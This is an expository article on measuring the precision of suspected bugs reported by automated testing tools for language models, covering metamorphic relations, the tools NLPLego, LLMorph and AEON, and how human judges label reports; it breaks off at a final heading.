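# Estimating the Precision of Automatically Reported Model Bugs with Human Judges

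## What is an automatically reported model bug, and why is there no answer key?

Automated testing of language models means running a model on large numbers of machine-made inputs and using a program to pick out the outputs that look wrong. The model may be a small one trained for a single task, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable, or a large language model like those behind today's chatbots. Each output picked out is a suspected bug, or "report", that no person has checked yet. One run can produce hundreds of thousands of reports. Some are real mistakes by the model. Others are caused by the testing tool, which may have garbled a sentence or paired a good sentence with the wrong expected answer. Telling them apart takes a human reader, and the tool's precision is the share of reports that readers confirm as real mistakes.

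### Inputs without answers

This reading would be unnecessary if every input came with its correct output. In software engineering, a "test oracle" is whatever is used to decide whether an output is correct, such as a labelled answer, a formal specification, a rule or a person. The test oracle problem is that most programs have no oracle that a machine could run.

In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues collected 694 publications on the subject. They reported that researchers had spent nearly four decades getting much better at generating test inputs automatically, but that none of those advances helped anyone decide whether a program's response to an input was right. A machine can check outputs against a formal specification, but most testers in industry don't have one and must check the program's behaviour themselves, case by case. Barr and colleagues also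 define a "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, but acknowledge that nobody can know it except in trivial cases.

The problem is harder for language because nobody has a formal specification of what an English sentence means, so people write the answers. SQuAD 2.0, a widely used collection of reading-comprehension questions, has more than 100,000 questions with answers and over 50,000 that the accompanying text does not answer, which crowdworkers had to write. Text to feed into a model is easy to get by comparison, but labels are scarce, as Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) point out in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*.

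A tester also can't assume that a labelled example keeps its label after being altered, because the alteration may change the right answer. For example, adding "not" to a favourable review can make it unfavourable. When a model outputs free text, an answer key lists only some of the acceptable answers, so a mismatch with the key is weak evidence of a bug.

### Checking one output against another

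The usual way to test without an answer key is to check whether two outputs are consistent with each other, rather than whether one output is right. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed this for ordinary programs. One example is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that the path it returns is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from *x* to *y* must equal the shortest distance from *y* to *x*. So a tester who doesn't know the true distance can still run the program in both directions and compare the lengths. If they differ, the program has a fault.

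Chen and colleagues present a path-finding function with an error in one line. For the route from *c* to *a* in a small network, it returns a length of 34, which looks plausible. Searching from *a* to *c*, and separately from *c* to *b* and from *b* to *a*, reveals the error.

A rule of this sort is a metamorphic relation. Cho and colleagues give the standard definition. Let *f* be the program or model under test and let *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ be two or more inputs to it. A metamorphic relation is an implication from a relation among the inputs, *R*ᵢ, to a relation among the outputs, *R*ₒ:

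*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ))

The tester transforms a source input into a follow-up input so that *R*ᵢ holds between the two, then runs the model on both. If *R*ᵢ holds but *R*ₒ does not hold between the outputs, the tool reports a suspected bug. For the path-finder, *R*ᵢ is "the same network with the end points swapped" and *R*ₒ is "the same length".

Cho and colleagues built a tool, LLMorph, that does this to large language models. One of the failures it found was in GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. The task was natural language inference, in which the model receives a premise and a hypothesis and must answer "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the two are incompatible, and "neutral" otherwise. Here *R*ᵢ was "*x*₂ is a paraphrase of *x*₁" and *R*ₒ was *f*(*x*₁) = *f*(*x*₂), since rewording a text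 should not change what follows from it. The correct answer depended on whether a man who is playing is also performing. GPT-4 answered "neutral" to the original wording and "entailment" to the paraphrase.

The bug was detected by comparing two words, but a person had to decide which word was wrong. Cho and colleagues judged "neutral" to be correct, because the man could be playing at home. GPT-4 had therefore labeled the source input correctly and the follow-up incorrectly, so it would have passed an ordinary test that used only the original sentence and its label.

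Cho and colleagues searched the literature up to mid-2024 and found 191 distinct relations for language tasks in 44 papers. Most require the two outputs to be equivalent, but many require them to differ. For example, adding a negation should change the answer. Some specify only the direction of the change, such as that replacing a full stop with an exclamation mark should make the sentiment stronger.

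### What a violation proves

A violation shows only that something in the test is inconsistent. The fault could be in the source output, the follow-up output, the altered input or the comparison between the outputs.

A tester of a squaring function can use the relation *x*² = (−*x*)². Negating a number and comparing two numbers are both exact, so any violation is the program's fault. With language, both steps can go wrong. When LLMorph inserted a spelling mistake into "What is the capital of Chile?", it changed "capital" to "apitpul", and it seems harsh to blame a model for then getting the question wrong. To compare two free-text answers, LLMorph uses a small language model that scores how similar their meanings are. Asked how Charles I and Charles II are related, a model may say "son" one time and "successor" the next. Both are right, but LLMorph can still count them as a mismatch.

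False alarms are common. Cho and colleagues ran 561,267 tests on three models, each pairing a source input with its follow-up, and 99,099 of the tests broke their relation. The researchers read 967 of these violations and found a real model error in 62%. They drew equal numbers from every combination of model, task and relation, so this figure is an average across combinations, not the rate among all violations. They also had labels for the source inputs. In about 11% of all tests, the relation broke even though the source answer matched its label, and the researchers infer that the follow-up answer was probably wrong. This inference is a little too strong, because many of the violations they read were false alarms and the follow-up inputs had no labels to check against.

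### Why precision and not recall

A suspected bug that the tool reports is a true positive if it is a real error of the model tested, and a false positive otherwise. Precision is the share of reported suspected bugs that are true positives. Recall is the share of the model's real errors that the tool reports.

Suppose a tool files 100 reports and 90 of them describe real errors. Its precision is 90%. If the model made 1,000 errors on the same inputs, the tool's recall is only 9%. A person can measure precision by reading all the reports, or estimate it from a random sample. Measuring recall also requires finding the errors the tool missed, which means labelling the outputs it didn't flag, and the tool was meant to save people that work. One could label a random sample of those outputs, but if errors are rare there, the sample has to be large to contain enough of them for a reliable estimate.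 It also gives no information about inputs that the tool never generated.

There are probably many unreported errors, because a metamorphic relation catches only inconsistency and a model can be consistently wrong. Cho and colleagues could observe this because they ran their tests on labeled datasets, although the method is meant for data without labels. In about 27% of their tests, the relation held but the source answer was wrong according to its label. The figure ranged from 13% for sentiment to 57% for relation extraction, the task of naming how two people or things in a text are connected. The 57% is surely inflated, since a relation extraction answer can be correct without matching the label, but even a 13% rate means many errors go unreported.

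Software testers faced the same situation earlier with static code analysers, which scan source code without running it and warn about likely defects. These tools produce enormous numbers of warnings, and nobody has a complete list of the defects in a real program. In *A Critical Comparison on Six Static Analysis Tools*, Lenarduzzi, Lujan and colleagues (2021) ran six analysers on 47 Java projects and obtained about 13.5 million warnings. Two of the researchers then checked a sample of fewer than 400 warnings from each tool. Precision ranged from 18% to 86%. The researchers did not attempt to measure recall, citing the lack of a comprehensive ground truth.

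Checkstyle had the highest precision, 86%, largely because it warns about simple problems that are hard to get wrong, such as indentation that doesn't follow the project's standard. Acting on these warnings makes the code tidier but does little about defects. The other five tools, which mostly look for harder problems, all had a precision of 57% or lower. A tool can therefore have high precision either because its checks are careful or because the problems it looks for are easy to detect.

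Developers can now also have one language model grade the outputs of another, and every output that this LLM judge marks as a failure is a suspected bug like any other. This method needs no metamorphic relation, but it does not solve the oracle problem, because the LLM judge can also be wrong and someone has to find out how often.

### NLPLego

Ji, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Intergenerational Test Generation for Natural Language Processing Applications*, presented NLPLego, a tool that generates related sentences from a single one. It strips the sentence down to its grammatical core, then puts the removed phrases back one at a time, often with a word changed. They tested it on reading comprehension (answering a question about a passage), sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive or negative) and question similarity (deciding whether two questions mean the same). They reported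 an overall precision of about 95.7%, which matches the simple average of six figures, one for each task and model pair.

Each of the three tasks has its own metamorphic relation, and these relations rest on rather different assumptions. In reading comprehension, NLPLego rewords parts of the passage with synonyms, and the answer to the question should keep its meaning. This is sound as long as the rewording preserves the sense of the passage. In question similarity, NLPLego pairs a question with a longer version of itself, on the assumption that the extra words change the meaning. For example, it pairs "Why do folks ask questions on Quora?" with the same question plus "that a Google search could answer faster and more quickly". If a model labels the two equivalent, NLPLego reports a bug. The assumption looks safe in this example, but it is less safe when the added phrase only spells out what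 the reader would have understood anyway.

The sentiment relation is unusual because the model under test labels the fragment that is added to the sentence. Adding a positive fragment should not make a sentence more negative, so NLPLego files a report if the model's probability for "negative" rises by more than 0.1 (and likewise with the signs reversed). In one published example, ERNIE 2.0, a language model from the Chinese company Baidu, rated "A movie" and "tv" as positive but "A tv movie" as negative, with the probability of "negative" up by 0.828. A reader can see that something is wrong there without deciding whether "tv" is a positive word. However, Ji and colleagues noticed when they inspected outputs at random that NLPLego cannot detect the error if the model misjudges both the fragment and the new sentence.

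## What exactly does precision count, and what makes a report false?

Precision is the fraction of reports that are true, so before computing it a tester has to decide what a report must show to count as true and what counts as one report. Testers who decide these differently can get quite different figures from the same model outputs.

For NLPLego, Ji and colleagues use the standard formula. Let *B* be the set of suspected bugs that the judges read, and let *v*(*b*) be 1 if they rule report *b* true and 0 if they rule it false. Then, summing over every *b* in *B*,

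precision = Σ *v*(*b*) / |*B*|

where |*B*| is the number of reports.

Ji and colleagues use a loose rule for *v*, counting a report as true if it is "related to" incorrect behaviour by the model. An NLPLego report rests on at least two outputs, and this wording lets a judge confirm it without settling which output is wrong, or whether the model went wrong in the way the metamorphic relation assumes. Some looseness makes sense, because a broken relation shows only that something is inconsistent. But it also lets a report be true by luck. If the tool garbles a sentence and the model happens to have misread the original, the report is related to a real error, even though the garbled sentence did not help reveal it.

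### An error anywhere in the bundle

A tool for testing translation software has an even more generous rule. In *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation*, He, Meister and Su (2019) assumed that two sentences differing in one word should usually get translations with the same grammatical structure. Their tool swaps one noun or adjective at a time in an English sentence, translates every version into Chinese with Google Translate or Bing Microsoft Translator, and measures how much the structure of each new translation differs from that of the original's translation. Google translated "I live on campus with smart people" correctly, but when the tool replaced "smart" with "tall", the Chinese meant "I live on campus, I am tall."

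The tool files at most one report, called an issue, for each original sentence. An issue contains the original and the *k* altered sentences whose translations differ most from the original's. He and colleagues count the whole issue as accurate if the translation of the original or any of those altered sentences has an error. They ran the tool on 200 sentences from news articles. The best version reported 92 issues for Google, of which 64 were accurate at *k* = 1 and 68 at *k* = 3, so accuracy rose from 69.5% to 73.9%. For Bing it rose from 70% to 78%.

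Precision could not have fallen as *k* increased, because a larger *k* only adds chances for an issue to contain an error. Suppose a translator gets 30% of all sentences wrong and its errors are independent. A tool that picked sentences at random would then score 51% with two sentences in each issue and 76% with four. Errors in near-identical sentences are not independent, so the real effect is smaller. Still, a reader can't tell how much of the 73.9% is due to the tool without knowing how often Google gets ordinary news sentences wrong.

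He et al. argue, reasonably, that checking three sentences takes no more effort than checking one, because the sentences in an issue differ by a single word. Their figure fairly measures whether opening an issue is worth a developer's time, but it doesn't measure the share of flagged translations that are wrong, which could be much lower.

### What counts as one report

NLPLego builds many variants from one seed sentence, so a single mistake by the model can appear in dozens of reports. In reading comprehension, NLPLego produced 46,858 raw reports for ALBERT, a compact language model from Google. Ji and colleagues merged reports that had the same question and the same predicted answer, and removed bugs that the original dataset examples had already exposed. That left about 1,100 reports.

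Merging duplicate reports can raise or lower precision. Suppose 1,000 raw reports come from 100 distinct suspicious answers. Ninety answers are real errors that appear in five reports each. The other ten are false alarms that appear in 55 reports each because the same bad synonym was used in many variants. Precision is 45% if the tester counts raw reports and 90% if they count distinct answers. If real errors had more reports per answer than false alarms, merging would lower precision.

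A developer who wants to know how many different things are wrong with a model should prefer the merged count, but one verdict has to cover every report in a merged group. Two reports may share a question and an answer but have differently reworded passages. If the rewording changed what a passage says, an answer that is wrong for one passage may be acceptable for the other.

Screening against the seed set removes reports built on questions the model already gets wrong. Such reports have a good chance of describing real errors, so removing them probably lowers precision. It still makes sense, because the tool should get credit only for errors that the existing questions missed. He and colleagues made the opposite choice and counted an issue as accurate even if the error was in the translation of the original sentence. But they counted distinct errors separately. At *k* = 3, the issues for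 Google contained 55 distinct errors in the translations of original sentences and another 79 that appeared only in the translations of altered ones.

### Which average

NLPLego's 95.7% is a plain average of six precision figures, which count equally even though the number of reports behind each varies widely. NLPLego produced 1,732 reports for reading comprehension, 5,301 for sentiment analysis and 261,879 for question similarity. Weighting each figure by its number of reports lowers the average to about 92.8%. This is close to the precision for question similarity alone, because that task supplies 97% of the reports.

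A precision of 92.8% means about 19,400 of the 268,912 reports are false, compared with about 11,600 if precision were 95.7%.

Both averages are reasonable. The weighted one suits someone about to read all the reports, because it gives the share of them that are real. Someone wondering how the tool would do on a new task might prefer the plain average, because it counts every task equally, however many reports each produced. The weighted average also depends on the earlier decision about merging. If Ji and colleagues had kept all 46,858 raw reports for ALBERT, reading comprehension would have had far more weight.

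The rates behind either average can also vary widely. *LLMORPH* (2026), a short paper on the LLMorph tool, reports false positive rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. A tester could therefore raise the tool's average precision a good deal by dropping its worst relations, without making the others more reliable.

### How a report goes wrong

Cho and colleagues read a sample of LLMorph's violations by hand and sorted them using seven labels, one for true positives and six for kinds of false positive.

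| Label | When the reader applies it |
|---|---|
| True positive | The relation exposed a real error by the model |
| Faulty input | The transformation changed the text too much, or too little |
| Faulty comparison | The program misjudged whether two outputs match |
| Faulty comparison, question answering | Both outputs mean "unknown", but the program treats them as different |
| Faulty comparison, relation extraction | The outputs name different relations, and both are correct |
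| Senseless relation | Input and output are as specified, but the relation makes no sense for this text |
| Other | Anything else, such as an empty output |

Faulty inputs were the most common cause of false positives. Most of the relations require the model's answer to stay the same, so the usual fault is an unintended change of meaning. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. From "My car has four wheels", a model correctly concludes that the speaker owns a car. A tool then replaces "car" in the premise with the broader word "vehicle". The conclusion no longer follows, since the vehicle could be a quad bike, and the model correctly changes its answer to "unknown". The tool reports a bug because the two answers differ.

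A relation that expects a different answer produces a false report when the input changes too little, such as when NLPLego lengthens a question with a phrase that adds nothing new.

Whether a change is harmless depends on the task. Cho and colleagues point out that replacing "tallest" with its synonym "highest" in a question about buildings doesn't change the answer. Replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review is also an ordinary synonym substitution, but it may legitimately raise the review's sentiment score.

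The comparison of outputs is the other main source of error. It caused no trouble in natural language inference, where the model picks one of three fixed words and the program checks whether the words match. Free text is much harder to compare. In question answering, 31% of the false positives arose because the program treated "unknown" and a similar reply as different answers. In relation extraction, 24% arose because there was more than one right answer. For instance, David Bowie is both the singer and the author of "Space Oddity".

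Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, rightly remarks that the similarity score LLMorph uses to compare answers "effectively becomes part of the oracle", so the choice of cut-off affects which reports exist. Cho and colleagues set their cut-offs by hand on trial data to keep 75% of the true positives, accepting the loss of the other quarter in exchange for fewer false alarms. Similarly, when He and colleagues raised the structural difference needed for a report from 4 to 15, accuracy at *k* = 1 for Bing rose from 70% to 86%, but the tool reported fewer issues.

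Their translation tool shows both kinds of fault. It once turned "on the way" into "on the fact", which naturally has a very different Chinese translation. The program that analyses grammar also makes mistakes. A translator may render the same phrase as "10 years from now" in one sentence and "after 10 years" in the next, which are both correct but have different structures.

Sometimes the transformation and the comparison both work as intended, but the relation doesn't hold for the input. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) gives a clear example from ordinary software. It describes MetaFOE, which has a language model write metamorphic tests for programs. One test relied on the assumption that adding spaces to the end of a YAML file, a common configuration format, would not change what a program reads from it. This is usually true, but YAML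 has a syntax for blocks of text in which trailing spaces can become part of the content, so the program was right to return something different. After ChatGPT patched the test, it no longer failed on the examples ChatGPT had been shown, but other false positives remained.

Cho and colleagues applied the "senseless relation" label to just one of the 967 violations they read. I would not conclude from this that relations almost always apply.

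The boundary between the labels is unclear because a reader could blame the "superb" example on either the synonym or the assumption that synonyms never affect sentiment.

The definition of a false report can also affect the measured precision. Zhou and colleagues built a tool, LGMT, to test logical reasoning. It rewrites a problem in formal logic, using rules that guarantee the new problem is equivalent, and then translates it back into English. They count a report as false only if the translation back into English changed the problem's meaning or the model's answer was misread, and they count every other report as a real defect. They found five false reports in a sample of 360, a rate of about 1.4%. But people read only the 54 reports that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, had flagged as doubtful, so they would have missed any false report among the other 306.

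### Nearly half false alarms

Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, asked people outside the research team to check reports from four existing techniques that alter the words of a text. The techniques produced 8,000 test cases for sentiment analysis, natural language inference and question similarity, and the models' answers to 3,262 of them counted as errors. Huang and colleagues drew 500 of these, 100 from each of five datasets, and three crowdworkers judged each one. The workers did the task themselves, for example saying whether a review was positive, and rated from 1 to 5 how natural the text was and how well it kept the original meaning.

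A report was a false alarm if the label most workers chose differed from the technique's expected label, which happened in 44% of cases. One technique changed "a frustrating patchwork" to "a sparkling patchwork" but kept negative as the expected label. Workers also rated 71% of the texts below the standard for preserving meaning and 57% below the standard for naturalness. Only 15% met both standards.

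The meaning changed in 71% of the reports and only 44% were false alarms, so in at least 27% the meaning changed but the label did not. For example, moving a film from the living room to the cinema changes what a review says, but not whether the reviewer enjoyed it. A judge who rejects every report with a changed meaning will therefore reject real bugs.

The 44% may be a little too high. In a task with two labels, if the expected label is wrong, the model's different answer must be right. Natural language inference has three labels, so both can be wrong, as when the technique expects "entailment", the model answers "contradiction" and the workers say "neutral". Under Huang and colleagues' rule, this is a false alarm, but under the "related to" test for NLPLego it would probably be a true positive.

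Huang and colleagues also mistakenly write that only 1,435 of the 8,000 cases trigger real errors. That figure is 44% of 3,262, so it is the estimated number of false alarms. There would be about 1,830 real errors.

Their remedy is AEON, a program that scores each altered text for similarity to the original and for naturalness. Because most words in the two texts are identical, comparing whole texts can miss the one change that matters, so AEON also compares the few words around each change. Of the reports that passed its thresholds, 26% were false alarms. That is a large improvement, but a person still has to catch the remaining false alarms.

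False alarms also do damage if developers train a model on the reports, because the model learns the wrong labels. When Huang and colleagues retrained a sentiment model on randomly chosen test cases, adding a few helped, but accuracy and robustness fell as they added more.

### Sentences nobody would write

A report is harder to judge when the expected answer is right and the model gets it wrong, but the input is bizarre. Huang and colleagues want to filter out such inputs because real users rarely write them and because odd wording can obscure the meaning. They cite "a relationship that is costly of our respect", which a technique had made from "worthy of our respect". The right label for that phrase is hard to determine.

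*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) counts an image recognition input as valid if a person can confidently give it one of the labels the task allows. A photograph of a car is not a valid input for a program that classifies animals. A digitally altered picture of a dog can be valid even if it looks extremely unrealistic, because anyone can see that it shows a dog.

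*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) draws a similar distinction for language. In its survey, 378 people assessed over 3,000 texts, some altered to fool a model. An altered text is valid if people find the same relevant meaning in it as in the original, and natural if they think a person wrote it. The paper argues that attacks on systems that deal with people should meet both standards. Requiring both is sensible if the aim is to imitate real users, but naturalness doesn't affect whether the model's answer is correct.

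One of LGMT's rules rewrites the conclusion "TikTok has chat features or video features" by adding "or five times five equals one". The wording is unnatural, but because the addition is false, joining it with "or" cannot change whether the conclusion follows, and a model that changes its answer has made a mistake. Across six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, rewritten conclusions produced inconsistent answers about 34% of the time. Zhou and colleagues rightly count these as defects.

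Misspellings are less clear. Cho and colleagues treated "What is the apitpul of Chile?" as a faulty input, but many readers would guess "capital" and answer "Santiago" with some confidence. By Riccio and Tonella's criterion, a model that failed to give that answer would have a real bug. Two careful judges could disagree about this report without either misreading it. It seems better to ask judges separately whether the right answer is clear and whether anyone would write the text. The first answer should decide whether the report is true, and the second can help a developer decide whether the bug is worth fixing.

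### Failing every time

A report that fails on every run is not necessarily more trustworthy than one that fails once, even though language models can give different answers to the same input. Cho and colleagues reran the inputs for all 99,099 violations from their first run nine more times, and 28% failed in all ten runs.

Among the hand-labelled reports, 21% of true positives and 23% of false positives failed all ten times, so consistent failure is little evidence that a report is correct. If about 62% of reports are true to begin with, keeping only those that failed all ten times would lower precision to about 60% and discard 79% of the real errors.

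Cho and colleagues think the two rates are probably close by coincidence, because the kinds of false positive behave very differently when rerun. Those with a faulty input failed on all ten runs in 46% of cases, more than twice the rate for real errors. The garbled text is the same on every run, so a model that responds to it sensibly will keep breaking the relation. False positives from a faulty comparison failed every time in at most 11% of cases, since the model often words its answer differently on the next run and the program then accepts it. Rerunning a test can therefore help weed out bad comparisons, but the remaining reports will include a larger share of bad inputs.

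## How do human judges label the suspected bugs?

Ji and colleagues hired eight graduate students to check NLPLego's reports. All the test sentences were in English, so the researchers chose students who were majoring in English and had each studied it for more than four years. Before the students started, the researchers described the task to them and trained them to make sure they understood it.

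The students then checked tables of suspected bugs. For reading comprehension, they checked all the reports left after merging. The other two tasks had many more reports, so each student checked a sample of 100. What they saw and had to decide depended on the task.

| Task | What the judge saw | What the judge had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | A passage, a question and the model's answer | Is the answer wrong? |
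| Sentiment analysis | The original sentence, the added fragment, the new sentence, the model's label for each, and the change in probability | Should the new sentence be more positive or more negative than the original? |
| Question similarity | Two questions and the model's output | Do the questions mean the same? |

Two students reviewed each report, marked it as a true or false positive, and noted the cause of each false positive. If they disagreed, all eight students discussed the report and agreed on a verdict. Ji and colleagues used more than one judge because people can disagree about what counts as an error. A second judge also catches mistakes caused by inattention.

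The judges' answers directly determine whether a reported bug is real for reading comprehension and question similarity, but less directly for sentiment. In reading comprehension, the bug is real if the judge thinks the model's answer is wrong. In question similarity, it is real if the model called two questions equivalent and the judge thinks they differ.

### A question about change

Ji and colleagues asked judges which way a sentence's sentiment should move when NLPLego added a fragment, rather than whether the sentence was positive or negative. This question fits the metamorphic relation, which is also about the direction of change, and is often easier to answer. Many readers would struggle to say whether "It's an attempt" is positive or negative, but most would say that adding "brave" makes it more positive.

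However, judges can't tell from the direction alone whether a report is true. In one published example, NLPLego removed "brave" from "It's a brave attempt", leaving the slightly ungrammatical "It's a attempt". RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, rated both the shortened sentence and the word "brave" negative, but it rated the full sentence positive, with a probability of "positive" 0.990 higher than for the shortened sentence. Adding a negative fragment should not make a sentence more positive, so NLPLego filed a report. A judge would probably say that the full sentence should be more positive, as RoBERTa rated it, but the report is still true because RoBERTa was wrong to label "brave" negative.

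Now suppose NLPLego adds "clever" to "It isn't a thriller". The model labels "clever" positive but gives "It isn't a clever thriller" a higher probability of being negative. The judge agrees that the new sentence should be more negative, so the model's prediction again changed in the right direction. But this report is a false positive. The model also labelled the fragment correctly, and the relation broke only because "isn't" reversed the effect of the added word. Ji and colleagues found that negation was a main source of false positives in sentiment analysis.

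In both cases the judge agrees with the direction in which the model moved, but one report is true and the other is false. To tell them apart, the judge must also assess the model's label for the fragment. NLPLego's judges could see that label, and their training may have covered how to assess it, but the question that Ji and colleagues describe doesn't include it. Two judges who interpret every sentence the same way could therefore reach different verdicts.

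Judges can also choose between only two directions. A judge who thinks "tv" doesn't change the sentiment of "A movie" has no obvious answer, even though the model's prediction clearly should not have become much more negative.

### Who should judge

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning*, tested Google Translate and Bing Microsoft Translator with a tool called STP. It removes words from an English sentence and reports a suspected bug if the Chinese translation of the shortened sentence differs too much from the translation of the original. They recruited 20 graduate students as judges, all native Chinese speakers who had been learning English for more than ten years. Translation judges need both languages, and native speakers are more likely to notice when a Chinese sentence is subtly wrong. For NLPLego, students of English were a good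 choice for spotting garbled sentences, but it is less clear that their training helps them decide whether a film reviewer's phrase is praise.

Cho and colleagues judged LLMorph's reports themselves, using a web interface they built to highlight the differences between the texts. They knew the relations well, which matters when choosing among seven labels. But they also knew which labels would make their own tool look better. The 62% precision they reported is not very flattering, so there is no particular reason to suspect them of leniency, though using outside judges would have avoided this concern.

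Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to assess images that five test generators had made to fool image classifiers. Crowdworkers have no stake in the result, but some may click at random to finish quickly. Riccio and Tonella therefore accepted only workers with an approval rate above 95% on earlier tasks. They also put an image with an obvious answer in every survey and rejected the answers of anyone who got it wrong. These checks catch careless workers, but a careful worker who has misunderstood the task can still pass them.

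To reduce misunderstandings, the researchers gave the workers a simple task. For pictures of digits, the workers chose a digit from 0 to 9 or said that the picture didn't show one. From these answers the researchers could work out whether an image was valid and whether it still showed the original digit, so the workers didn't have to decide whether an input was valid or a classifier had a bug. Huang and colleagues gave their crowdworkers the same kind of task. With this approach, the researchers apply the same definition of a bug to every report afterwards.

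### One reader or two

Cho and colleagues divided their 967 violations among three authors and describe no overlap between the shares. Each label therefore depends on one person's judgment, and nobody can calculate how often the authors would have agreed. Dividing the work can also distort comparisons between tasks. If one author had labeled most of the relation extraction violations and was stricter than the others, that task would seem to produce more false positives. Assigning violations at random prevents this, but it doesn't show how much the judges differ.

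Judges can differ considerably. In *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, three authors independently labelled the same 127 apparent failures as genuine errors, bad or ambiguous test items, or format mismatches. They counted 101, 105 and 110 genuine errors, or 80% to 87% of the sample. The sample deliberately included extra doubtful cases, so the three would probably differ less on a random one. If they had split the items among themselves, as Cho and colleagues did, they could not have seen this variation.

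Ji and colleagues, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, and Riccio and Tonella all used two judges per item. Two is the minimum for measuring agreement, and it doubles the labour of using one. The first two groups discussed their disagreements, while Riccio and Tonella discarded the images on which their judges disagreed. This removed half of the 20 images of everyday objects from one generator.

### What to hide from the judges

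Zhang, Zhai and colleagues also ran five competing tools and mixed all the reports together so that the students would not know which came from STP. This protects against bias from a judge who wants the new tool to win, or who thinks the researchers want it to. An observant student could still learn to recognise STP's reports, because STP deletes words while several of the other tools replace a single word. Ji and colleagues also measured the precision of a competing tool, CheckList, but do not mention mixing the reports.

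Riccio and Tonella put images from every generator into each survey. This helps even if the judges don't favour any generator, because a pair of unusually strict judges would lower every generator's score instead of just one.

The model's own output can also influence a judge. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people labelled texts, some of whom saw a language model's suggested labels. The suggestions made people more confident and moved their labels towards the model's, but did not make them faster. Models appeared much more accurate when scored against these people's labels than against labels from people who had seen no suggestions.

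NLPLego's judges saw the model's sentiment labels and the change in probability before giving their answer. Seeing the labels may have drawn them towards agreeing with the model, while knowing that the tool had flagged the case as a suspected bug may have drawn them towards disagreeing. It is safer for judges to answer from the text alone before seeing the model's output, and for anyone checking earlier labels to relabel the cases before seeing those labels. In *TRAPSBench* (2026), a study of models that answer unanswerable questions about images, two authors relabelled 100 failures without seeing an LLM judge's labels.

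### Checking the input first

The students who judged reports for Zhang, Zhai and colleagues checked whether the English sentences were grammatical and made sense before looking at any translation. If both sentences in a report were faulty, they marked it as a false positive. Otherwise, they looked for a mistranslation of a sentence that had passed the check, then recorded which sentence was responsible. The order matters because a judge who sees a bad translation first may blame the translator without noticing that the English was nonsense.

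A report is kept if even one of its sentences is good, so this rule, like the one for NLPLego, counts some reports as true by chance.

In a separate exercise, Ji and colleagues had judges check the grammar and meaning of 400 generated sentences for each task. The judges found 94% to 97% of them correct. These sentences were a random sample of everything NLPLego had generated, not of the sentences in its reports. The reports probably contain a higher share of faulty sentences, because a garbled sentence is more likely to change the model's output and so trigger a report. A judge therefore still has to check the input in each report.

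### Practice rounds

Many research teams have their judges label a small batch, compare the results, discuss the differences and then continue labeling. They track agreement with kappa, which is 1 when judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

Agreement between judges can improve greatly after they discuss the labels. In *A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics*, Islam, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) sorted programmers' mistakes with deep learning libraries by type, cause and effect. Two of them independently labelled the first 5% of the posts they had collected from a programmers' forum, and kappa was close to 0. They then held a training session to clarify what the labels meant. At the next check, with 10% of the posts labelled, kappa was 0.82, and it later exceeded 0.90. In *Understanding and Detecting Annotation-Induced Faults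 of Static Analyzers*, Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2024) followed a similar routine with 246 faults in programs that check source code. Their kappa rose from 0.69 to 0.93 after one discussion.

Both increases are hard to interpret because the second batch included the first, so the judges were partly relabelling cases they had just discussed. Suppose two judges agree on 9 of 12 cases, discuss the other three, and then label the same 12 again along with 12 new ones. If they now agree on all the old cases and on 9 of the new ones, their overall agreement rises from 75% to 87.5%, even though they still agree on only 75% of the new cases.

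This can't explain all of the improvement that Islam and colleagues saw, because perfect agreement on the old posts and chance agreement on the new ones would give a kappa of only about 0.5. But in the study of analyser faults, the first batch was about 12 issues and the second about 25, so a few labels could account for the whole increase. The later rounds are better evidence, since each covered a further 10% of the issues and kappa stayed above 0.9.

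### Better judgement or a shared habit?

Agreement can rise because the judges have corrected a real misunderstanding, or because they have adopted the same arbitrary rule. Kappa increases either way.

Judges can agree perfectly and still be wrong if they were all taught the same mistaken rule. For question similarity, Ji and colleagues give a false positive in which both questions ask whether pilots do jobs "after investing in their CPL", and one adds in brackets what CPL stands for. If a trainer had told the judges that any added detail changes a question's meaning, they would all have wrongly marked this report, and every similar one, as a true bug.

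Some shared rules are harmless, and even necessary. The test for NLPLego is whether a report is "related to" a model's mistake. The answer depends partly on how broadly the researchers want to use those words, and two judges who use them differently aren't measuring the same thing. Training should settle how to use such terms, but it shouldn't instruct judges on whether two particular sentences mean the same thing.

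Researchers who use practice rounds often claim only that the rounds help judges agree. *Applying Inter-rater Reliability and Agreement in Grounded Theory Studies in Software Engineering* (2021) recommends refining the written definitions and labelling again until a statistic similar to kappa reaches 0.8, which it interprets as consensus on what the labels mean. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) is a review whose author released a set of graded items for outsiders to regrade without seeing the original grades. It explains that agreement will measure "reproducibility of the classification instrument rather than correctness of every grade".

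How well scoring trainees against an answer key tests correctness depends on who wrote the key. In *Audio Video Verbal Analysis (AVVA) for Capturing Classroom Dialogues* (2026), student coders study the definitions for about two hours and then practise on a short transcript. Those who agree too little with the researcher's coding get another day with extra material. This teaches them to code as the researcher does, so if the researcher had also built the tool under evaluation, the students would learn the researcher's blind spots too.

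A better answer key for bug reports would consist of cases that nobody disputes or that people unconnected to the tool have already settled. It would also help to give some reports to new judges who have the written guidelines but haven't attended the training. If they reach the same verdicts, the agreement probably doesn't depend on something the trainer said. However, a mistake in the guidelines could still mislead all the judges.

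### Before anyone talks

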